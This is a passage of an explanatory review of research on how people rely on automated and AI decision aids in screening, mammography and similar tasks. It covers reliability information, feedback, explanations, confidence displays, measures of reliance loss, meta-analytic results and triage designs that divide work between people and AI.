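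The risk may also differ between countries. The American evidence is about lay jurors, but court-appointed experts determine liability in some other legal systems (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

The simplest remedy is to tell operators how often the aid is right. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2009) in which participants had to tell friendly soldiers from hostile ones with the help of an aid. The aid was always right when it identified a soldier as a friend, but a soldier it labelled "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. Half of the participants were told the share of the aid's warnings that were correct (its positive predictive value). Du and colleagues report that this had a positive influence on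 trust and reliance, but they give no result for accuracy.

Their own experiment measured both. Sixty participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while looking for a person in images from four drones. They could see only one display at a time, so checking the images lowered their tracking score. A detector called out "Danger" when it found someone and was otherwise silent. Participants learned either how often it was right overall, how often its alarms and its silences were right (the predictive values), or what share of threats and of safe scenes it classified correctly.

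| What participants knew | Complied without checking | Relied on silence without checking | Right about threats | Tracking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 32% / 58% | 47% / 80% | 84% / 90% | 6.7 / 7.9 |
| Predictive values | 18% / 48% | 84% / 91% | 86% / 91% | 7.0 / 7.9 |
| Share of threats and safe scenes classified correctly | 33% / 55% | 38% / 60% | 85% / 90% | 6.0 / 7.1 |

In each cell, the first figure is for a detector that was right 74% of the time and the second for one that was right 90% of the time.

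Participants who knew the predictive values relied on the detector's silence more than the others did. Compliance and detection accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants who knew only the detector's success rates for threats and for safe scenes checked the images more often and tracked worse. Telling operators how far they can trust silence may therefore free their attention for other work without helping them find more targets. The experiment had no uninformed group, so it can't show whether any of this information is better than none.

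Other results are less encouraging. Most students in the soldier experiments still preferred their own decisions after learning how much better the aid had done, although Du and colleagues cite a later experiment by Dzindolet's group in which people rated an aid more favourably once they knew how many errors it had made. In face matching, teams performed worse than the accurate systems whether or not participants knew the systems' accuracy.

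### Feedback and training

Feedback after every decision had a clearer effect in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment. With the better aid, it raised compliance from 0.8 to 1.1 and reliance on silence from 0.6 to 1.2. It also raised d′ from 2.00 to 2.48, which corresponds to accuracy rising from about 84% to 89%. The aid alone was right 90% of the time, so even with feedback the students did no better than if they had always followed it. With the worse aid, students also followed the advice somewhat more when they had feedback, but their d′ stayed the same.

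Wiczorek and Meyer had expected feedback to work by raising trust in the better aid or by reducing overconfidence. But trust was about the same with and without feedback, and confidence was higher with it, though students may have been rating their confidence in the team's decisions instead of their own ability.

With feedback and the better aid, the students shifted their criterion by 2.3 on average, close to the ideal of 2.45. If they had all shifted by that amount and looked at the bars as carefully as before, their d′ would have been about 2.8 instead of 2.48. Feedback thus seems to have brought their average reliance close to the right amount, but they still followed the aid on some trials where they should have trusted the picture, or they looked at the picture less carefully than before.

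Such feedback is hard to provide at an airport, where nobody opens most of the bags that screeners clear. Training could provide it in advance, but in this experiment a short practice of 80 trials with the aid was not enough. All students had feedback on each practice trial, but those who then worked with the better aid without feedback did not do significantly better than students working alone.

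A different approach is to train operators on the task itself, which can improve the team's results by making the operators better at it, even if it doesn't change how they use the aid. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites a study of 5,717 screeners whose detection improved greatly during roughly the first 50 hours of computer-based training. In the experiment with guns and knives, certified screeners had an average d′ of 2.31 and students 1.32, and the aid did not bring the students up to the screeners' level.

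Operators might also learn when to doubt the aid. Wiczorek and Meyer recommend training them to recognize cases that are hard for the aid but easy for a person, though they did not test this. Another option is to let operators see the aid fail during practice. Operators who did so in the life-support experiments checked more thoroughly, though more checking does not necessarily mean fewer errors.

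### Explaining the advice

Researchers call a display "transparent" if it helps operators understand what an aid is doing and why. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 participants choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, then recommended one. All participants saw the aid's scores, and half also saw how it had adjusted them for conditions such as thunderstorms.

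The additional information raised correct acceptance of advice from 88% to 94%. A response counted as correct only if participants also identified whether the aid's information was accurate, so part of the gain may come from better answers to that question. The additional information also eliminated the extra under-reliance that Gegoff and colleagues otherwise found with a less reliable aid. Participants made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. When the aid was more reliable, they rejected wrong advice 65% of the time with the additional information and 67% without it.

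In Patton and colleagues' radar task, explaining the aid's choices increased trust but did not significantly improve accuracy. Half of the participants saw a reason for the aid's choice, for example that a particular ship had shadowed theirs on 13 of the previous 15 moves. They rated their trust in the aid at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for the other participants, but the two groups agreed with the aid about as often (88% and 86%). Across both groups, accuracy with the aid was 75%, although the aid itself was right 87% of the time.

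The participants did seem to read the explanation, because they paused for 2.3 seconds when it first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds just before. But they may not have learned much from it. Those who picked the right ship also identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, with or without the explanation. Gegoff and colleagues' display, by contrast, let participants compare each adjustment with the map and find the aid's mistakes. This supports Fok and Weld's view that explanations help mainly when people can use them to check an answer. A screener can't use an explanation to check a verdict on an X-ray image unless it points to something the screener can recognize.

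### Asking for a first judgment

Operators who must answer before seeing the advice can't copy it without looking, but they may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given. Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments can't show which effect is stronger. Students who answered first could not revise their answers after seeing the advice, so it could not affect their accuracy.

Telling people to look first doesn't seem to be enough. The mammogram readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to examine the films before looking at the computer's marks, but they still found fewer cancers than readers without the marks. A system that records a first answer would enforce the instruction, but people could still answer carelessly if they expected help afterwards.

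Reading a scan twice may protect radiologists legally. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports on another simulated case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, 75% of mock jurors faulted the radiologist, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. The patient's outcome was the same in both versions, so the second reading reduced blame without improving the diagnosis. A second reading also takes time, which reduces one of the main benefits of using AI.

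### Showing how certain the aid is

An operator who knows only an aid's overall reliability can't tell which verdicts to doubt. The aid can help by showing how certain each verdict is. In the bag-screening example, an operator who used this information ideally would get 964 of 1,000 bags right instead of 949.

Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, tested several ways of doing this, using coloured dots and a 93% reliable aid. In two experiments, the aid showed the strength of its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In a third, it expressed its confidence in words, with or without a visual display. Neither dependence on the aid nor accuracy differed much between formats, and the teams' performance again matched that of some of the least efficient models.

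Du and colleagues describe two more experiments. In the first, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) displayed rings around simulated sonar returns to show how likely each was to be a target, but the rings didn't help people tell targets from noise. In the second, Neyedli and colleagues (2011) compared ways of showing how likely an aid that identifies friendly soldiers was to be right. People relied on the aid more appropriately, and distinguished the soldiers better, when the display combined this likelihood with the aid's identification, or when it showed the likelihood as a random mesh instead of a pie chart. This suggests that format can matter in some tasks, though Bartlett and McCarley found no such benefit with dots.

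The effect was much larger in an experiment with mammograms. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an AI that sorts its predictions into three groups: reliable signs of cancer, reliable signs of no cancer, and uncertain cases in which radiologists should rely on their own judgment. Radiologists found 95% of cancers with this system, compared with 73.3% with a standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and the area under the curve did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

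It is unclear how much of the gain came from better reliance. Hall doesn't report how often readers followed the advice in each of the three groups. The test images also differed greatly from those in normal screening, since about a third of the women whom readers cleared without AI had cancer. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger studies and tests in more diverse screening populations are still needed.

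The AI's certainty can also determine whether a radiologist reads a mammogram at all. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study that applied this strategy to more than 40,000 past examinations. The strategy would have reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the number of cancers found or women recalled. Radiologists don't have to decide whether to rely on the AI for the mammograms it reads alone.

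## Does appropriate reliance determine how well the team performs?

There is a simple argument that it must. Once the operator and the aid are given, the team's decisions differ from the aid's only where the operator overrules it. In a yes-or-no task,

team's correct decisions = aid's correct decisions + correct overrulings − wrong overrulings

In the example with 200 bags, the aid is right on 180. The operator overrules it on 30, correctly on 12 and wrongly on 18, so the team is right on 174 bags, or 87%.

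The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show whether the operator overruled the aid too often or overruled it on the wrong bags. With the same number of overrulings, the team could have been right on anywhere from 75% to 91% of the bags, depending on which of the aid's verdicts the operator accepted.

Appropriate reliance determines the team's accuracy by definition if the term includes overruling the aid on the bags it gets wrong. If the term only means relying on the aid the right amount, the claim that it determines accuracy needs evidence.

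When there are more than two possible answers, a team can also be right even though the operator and the aid were both wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced trivia players answered a question, looked at suggestions from two AI systems and then settled on a final answer. In 5.5% of cases, the final answer was right although neither the players nor the AIs had been right at first. Measures of whose answer the team adopted can't explain those successes.

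### Separating the amount of reliance from the choice of cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* compares a team with the ideal decision-maker from the payoff definition of appropriate reliance. It divides the team's shortfall into a part due to the amount of reliance and a part due to accepting advice on the wrong cases. The calculation requires the operator's own answer, the aid's answer, the final decision and the correct answer for every case.

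| Quantity | Meaning | 200 bags |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level (γ) | Share of disagreements in which the final decision matches the aid's answer | 22/52 = 42% |
| Rational baseline (R₀) | Accuracy of the operator or the aid alone, whichever is better | 90% |
| Rational benchmark (R) | Accuracy of the ideal decision-maker | 98% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark (Rᵐ) | Accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who must accept the aid's answer exactly as often as the operator did | 91% |
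| Behavioural performance (B) | Accuracy of the actual team | 87% |

To reach 98%, the ideal decision-maker has to know which answer is right in every disagreement. They then get all 52 disputed bags right and fail only on the 4 bags where both answers are wrong.

In the mis-reliant benchmark, the same person can accept the aid's answer 22 times. They use all 22 acceptances on bags where only the aid is right, but have to reject its correct answer on the other 14 such bags. Those 22 bags, the 16 where only the operator is right, and the 144 where both are right add up to 182 correct answers.

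The two losses are

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

The denominator is the most the team could gain over its better member, here 8 percentage points. The operator's reliance loss is 7 points, or 0.875 of that possible gain, and the discrimination loss is 4 points, or 0.5. The two fractions add up to more than 1 because the team did worse than the aid alone.

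By this calculation, the operator lost more by overruling the aid too often than by overruling it on the wrong bags. When the two disagreed, the operator accepted the aid's answer 42% of the time and should have accepted it 69% of the time (36 out of 52).

### Why hindsight overstates what was attainable

No operator could have reached 98%, because nobody at a checkpoint knows who is right in every disagreement. The losses change considerably when measured against an ideal decision-maker who knows less.

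| What the ideal decision-maker knows | Share of the aid's answers to accept in disagreements | R | Rᵐ | Reliance loss (points) | Discrimination loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is right | 69% | 98% | 91% | 7 | 4 |
| How strong the operator's evidence is | 82% | 92% | 88% | 4 | 1 |
| Only whether the operator wanted to switch | 100% | 90% | 87% | 3 | 0 |

In the middle row, the operator uses the ideal contingent criterion, the bell curves have equal width, and errors are independent. Under these conditions, perfect use of the aid's verdicts yields 92%, so the team could gain only 2 points over the aid alone rather than 8.

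The last row uses only what the operator's choices reveal. The operator kept their own answer on 30 bags, and the aid was right on 18 of those. Someone who knew only this would do best to accept the aid's answer on all 52 bags, including those 30. The whole shortfall would then come from overruling the aid too often.

Judging reliance with hindsight can also hide a reliance problem. Suppose another operator accepts the aid's answer on 36 of the 52 bags but picks them at random. This team is right on about 87% of all bags, like the original one. In hindsight, the operator relied on the aid exactly the right amount, so the whole 11-point gap counts as discrimination loss. But an operator who can't tell good advice from bad could gain 3 points by accepting every verdict. A researcher using the hindsight measure might miss this and conclude that the operator needs help telling good advice from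 bad.

Hindsight is more misleading when people had less chance of knowing which advice to trust. In the trivia experiment, Gor and colleagues found that when the AI and the players disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to decide who was right worked about as well as chance. The teams had other clues, such as the AI's explanations, but some of the gap between their results and those of perfect choices was probably unavoidable.

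Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue that an AI should be judged partly by how well its confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. People often trust an AI more when it expresses high confidence, even if its information is inaccurate. A discrimination loss may therefore result as much from an uninformative aid as from a careless operator.

### Three experiments reanalysed

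*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* applies the two losses to data from three published experiments. The reanalyses use the hindsight benchmark, but the researchers report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases together.

An experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) counts most against the strong claim. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with advice from an AI, and some also saw explanations of the advice. The teams did better than the participants or the AI alone, but explanations brought no measurable improvement. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much.

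The reanalysis confirms that participants accepted the AI's advice more often than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the gap between their performance and the benchmark came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so making people more sceptical in general would have achieved little.

This result may be largely due to the experiment's design, because Bansal and colleagues made the AI about as accurate as the participants. When a person and an AI are equally accurate, each is right equally often when they disagree. A person who can't tell which is right will then do equally well by always following the AI, never following it or tossing a coin. How much people rely on the aid matters more when one of the two is clearly more accurate, as in most of the experiments with 93% reliable aids.

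The other two experiments only partly support this reading. Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was much better at this than they were. The ideal decision-maker did only slightly better with both the participants' answers and the AI's than with the AI's alone, so the teams had almost no chance of beating the AI. Participants did worse than they would have by always following the AI.

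Lai and Tan's participants did better when they saw the AI's overall accuracy than when they saw a heatmap of the words that had influenced it. The reliance loss was similar in both conditions, but the discrimination loss was smaller for those who saw the accuracy. The smaller discrimination loss is puzzling, because participants can't tell from one accuracy figure for the whole task which of the AI's verdicts are wrong. The reanalysis suggests that they learned something from the figure about how the AI's advice relates to the truth that they did not learn from the heatmap.

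In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants read a defendant's profile and predicted whether the person would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the profile, and others made their own prediction before seeing it. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first thus seems to have brought people's reliance closer to the ideal amount without helping them recognize bad advice.

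### Deepfakes and chest X-rays

These three experiments used text and criminal records, so their results are a poor guide to how people interpret images. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, analysed two visual tasks with a related method. They calculated the information value of a set of decisions, which is how much better an ideal decision-maker could do by seeing those decisions than by knowing only how common each outcome is.

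For deepfake detection, they used data from Groh and colleagues (2022), who had 5,524 people judge real and manipulated videos. They compared these judgments with everything an ideal decision-maker could learn from the AI's predictions, people's own decisions and seven features of the videos, such as blur or a flickering face.

| Decisions | Share of the available information value |
|---|---|
| People alone | About 15% |
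| People with the AI's predictions | About 30% |
| AI alone | About 65% |

People made better judgments with the AI, but their judgments kept less than half of the information in its predictions. Copying the AI every time would have kept all of it. This supports the strong claim better than the law school questions do, because simply relying on the AI more would have helped a great deal. The calculation doesn't show how much of the loss came from ignoring the AI too often and how much from ignoring it on the wrong videos.

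The people and the AI also seem to have used different clues. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved people's judgments more than the AI's, probably because the AI was already using that clue better. Knowing whether the video showed a person with dark skin would have helped the AI more. An ideal team could therefore do better than the AI alone, but the actual teams were far from doing so.

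However appropriately the operator relies on the aid, the team's performance is limited by what the operator knows that the aid doesn't. Guo and colleagues compared radiologists' written chest X-ray reports with the predictions of five AI models, using the results of two blood tests as the truth. Each model's predictions contained information that the reports lacked, and vice versa, so a good combination would outperform either alone. However, the radiologists had no AI advice and had not written their reports to predict blood tests. The analysis therefore shows what a team could gain, but it doesn't show how radiologists use AI advice.

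Guo and colleagues also tested whether a team performs better when the aid uses different information from the person. They had 421 people estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AIs. Both AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. The other used only features that participants understood, so its estimates gave them less new information.

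The AI with the extra features reduced participants' error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other, a small difference with overlapping 95% intervals. The difference grew when participants also saw which features gave the AI information that people usually miss. They then reduced their error by 6.9 points with the first AI and 5.3 with the second.

With the more informative AI, these highlights worked better than an ordinary explanation (5.9 points) or no explanation (6.0). This suggests that people can combine advice with their own knowledge more effectively if they know where the two differ. The same approach would be harder to apply to an X-ray image, which doesn't come with a short list of named features.

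### Do accurate beliefs about the aid improve performance?

In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) found that the calibration of people's trust in an automated aid explained little of how well they performed an X-ray screening task. If the amount of reliance determined performance, people with accurate beliefs about the aid should have performed clearly better.

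One possible reason is that moderately wrong beliefs do little harm. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* reports an experiment in which people estimated the amount of malignant cells in simulated X-ray scans. On average, they thought the advice was right 77% of the time, but it was right 90% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. The article suggests that this gap may partly explain why teams often do worse than the technology alone.

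In the signal detection model, though, the gap would reduce accuracy only slightly. Suppose an operator with a d′ of 2 uses a 90% reliable aid but believes it is 77% reliable. If they set their criterion perfectly for that belief, they get 916 of 1,000 bags right, compared with 930 if they knew the aid's true reliability and 841 without the aid. They therefore still gain most of the aid's benefit. Even if beliefs completely determined reliance, differences of this size would explain little of the variation in performance among people who also differ in how well they read X-rays.

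Reliance also depends only loosely on beliefs about the aid. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, trust correlated significantly with following the aid's alarms among the students but not among the certified screeners. It did not correlate significantly with accepting "no target" verdicts in either group. But these analyses covered only 12 screeners and about 15 students, so they would have detected only a strong relationship.

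Knowing one's own ability may matter too, since the right amount of reliance depends on how the operator compares with the aid. In a controlled experiment, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, 2024) found that AI helped people of low ability most. Among people of equal ability, it helped those who judged their own ability accurately more than those who didn't. People who had low ability and knew it gained most. Because the experiment separated the effect of accurate beliefs from that of ability, it is better evidence for the claim that appropriate reliance determines team performance than a correlation between trust and performance would be.

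Experiments that change people's reliance provide a more direct test. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants in a simulated drone inspection could look for potholes themselves or leave the search to the drone. When the weather turned bad, the drone became less reliable than the participants. Those who received no special warning kept relying on it, even though the change in weather was obvious and an indicator showed the drop in its reliability.

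Other groups got a cue when they seemed to be trusting the drone too much. All of these groups had a higher d′ in bad weather than the group without cues, though the difference was clearest for a verbal cue. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment is some evidence that correcting how much people rely on an aid improves performance. But the participants had to choose between their own inspection and the drone's, so they were less able to combine the two than a screener who sees both the image and the aid's verdict.

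### Why teams often do worse than their better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

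| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team and people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team and the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Teams of people and AI usually did better than people working alone, but on average they did worse than their better member alone. The average was slightly lower, at −0.27, for tasks in which people chose between set options, which include most pattern recognition tasks. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

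The last row fits the strong claim. In a yes-or-no task, a team can do worse than an AI that outperforms the operator only if the operator overrules the AI wrongly more often than correctly. But the meta-analysis compares results, not reliance, so it can't show whether people overruled the AI too often or in the wrong cases.

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They point to experiments with the same design but different tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. When classifying bird images, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

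However, the change from loss to gain doesn't require people to use the AI differently. Suppose that both tasks are yes-or-no tasks with independent errors, and that people always rely on the AI moderately, shifting their criterion by one standard deviation between its two verdicts. People who are right 81% of the time alone would reach 84% with an AI that is 73% accurate, which is better than either alone. People who are right 55% of the time alone would reach only 63% with the same AI, well below its own accuracy, because matching a much better AI requires almost complete deference.

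This simple model doesn't explain all of the success with birds, because even the ideal shift would give only 84%, and the teams reached 90%. Some participants in these experiments saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on that type of case, which could have helped them decide when to follow it. If there were more than two possible answers, agreement between a person and the AI would also have been stronger evidence than the model assumes.

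Results varied widely around these averages, and almost all of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the true benefit may be smaller than 0.64. Their data end in June 2023. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so AI now probably outperforms people on more tasks, and teams did worst on tasks where the AI was better.

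### Designs that take the choice away

More than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis left the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's output. The alternative, as in the Dutch mammography strategy, is to let the aid decide the cases where its confidence is high. If a person judges the remaining cases without seeing the aid's advice, nobody has to decide case by case how much to trust it.

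In the bag-screening example with a d′ of 2 for the operator and 3 for the aid, it works surprisingly well to let the aid decide every bag unless the operator is more likely to be right. About 152 of the 1,000 bags go to the operator, who is right on 84% of them, whereas the aid would be right on only 69%.

| Arrangement | Right out of 1,000 | Bags the operator judges |
|---|---|---|
| Aid decides every bag | 933 | 0 |
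| Operator sees every verdict, half the ideal criterion shift | 930 | 1,000 |
| Operator sees every verdict, ideal criterion shift | 949 | 1,000 |
| Aid decides the clear cases, operator judges the others alone | 956 | 152 |

The divided team beats even an operator who uses every verdict perfectly, because the division uses the aid's certainty, which a verdict alone doesn't convey. But the calculation assumes that the aid's certainty is a good guide to its accuracy and that the operator's errors are independent of the aid's. If the operator finds the same bags difficult as the aid does, they will be right on fewer than 84% of the bags they receive, and the advantage will shrink or disappear.

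Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested dividing work between people and an AI according to the AI's confidence. The task, at Google DeepMind, was to decide whether each of 1,918 AI-written sentences was accurate. A fact-checking AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the AI was right on 60.5% and the people on 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%.

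Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the 1.6-point gain may be somewhat overstated. The comparison also favours people because it uses majority votes, which cost more to collect than one person's judgment. But it shows that people can add something to an AI that is more accurate than they are, without having to decide when to trust it.

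Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people could see the search results and quotations the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation led to over-reliance. As people got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, so a division of work that suits beginners may need to change later. Fact-checking also differs from reading X-rays, because a quotation can settle whether a sentence is true, while a radiologist can rarely look up whether a shadow is a tumour.

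Breast cancer screening is the most developed application of this idea to images. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues that applied a commercial AI to 30,724 past examinations. In Norway, two radiologists normally read each examination. Under the proposed arrangement, the AI would read every examination first, and a radiologist would read only those it classifies as high-risk. This would have reduced radiologists' reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

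That is a small share, but no radiologist would have looked at those women's images. The 2.7% also counts only losses. Screening misses some cancers that are diagnosed before the next appointment, and the AI might flag some of these for a radiologist. The study can't show how many the radiologist would recognize, because it used past examinations. It also can't show how radiologists would read images if cancer were more common among their cases and they knew the AI had flagged every one. They might recall more women or trust the AI's selection too much.

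With triage, the radiologist therefore still decides how far to rely on the AI when judging whether a flagged examination shows cancer. For the examinations that the AI clears, the screening programme relies on it completely. The threshold determines how many examinations are cleared, so whoever sets it decides once, for thousands of women, when to rely on the AI. They can base that decision on data about past examinations, which a radiologist looking at one image can't easily do.

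There is still little evidence on how well such divisions of work perform in general. Only 3 of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The teams in those three experiments did slightly better than their better member on average (g = 0.22), but the 95% interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, which is consistent with either a substantial loss or a large gain.
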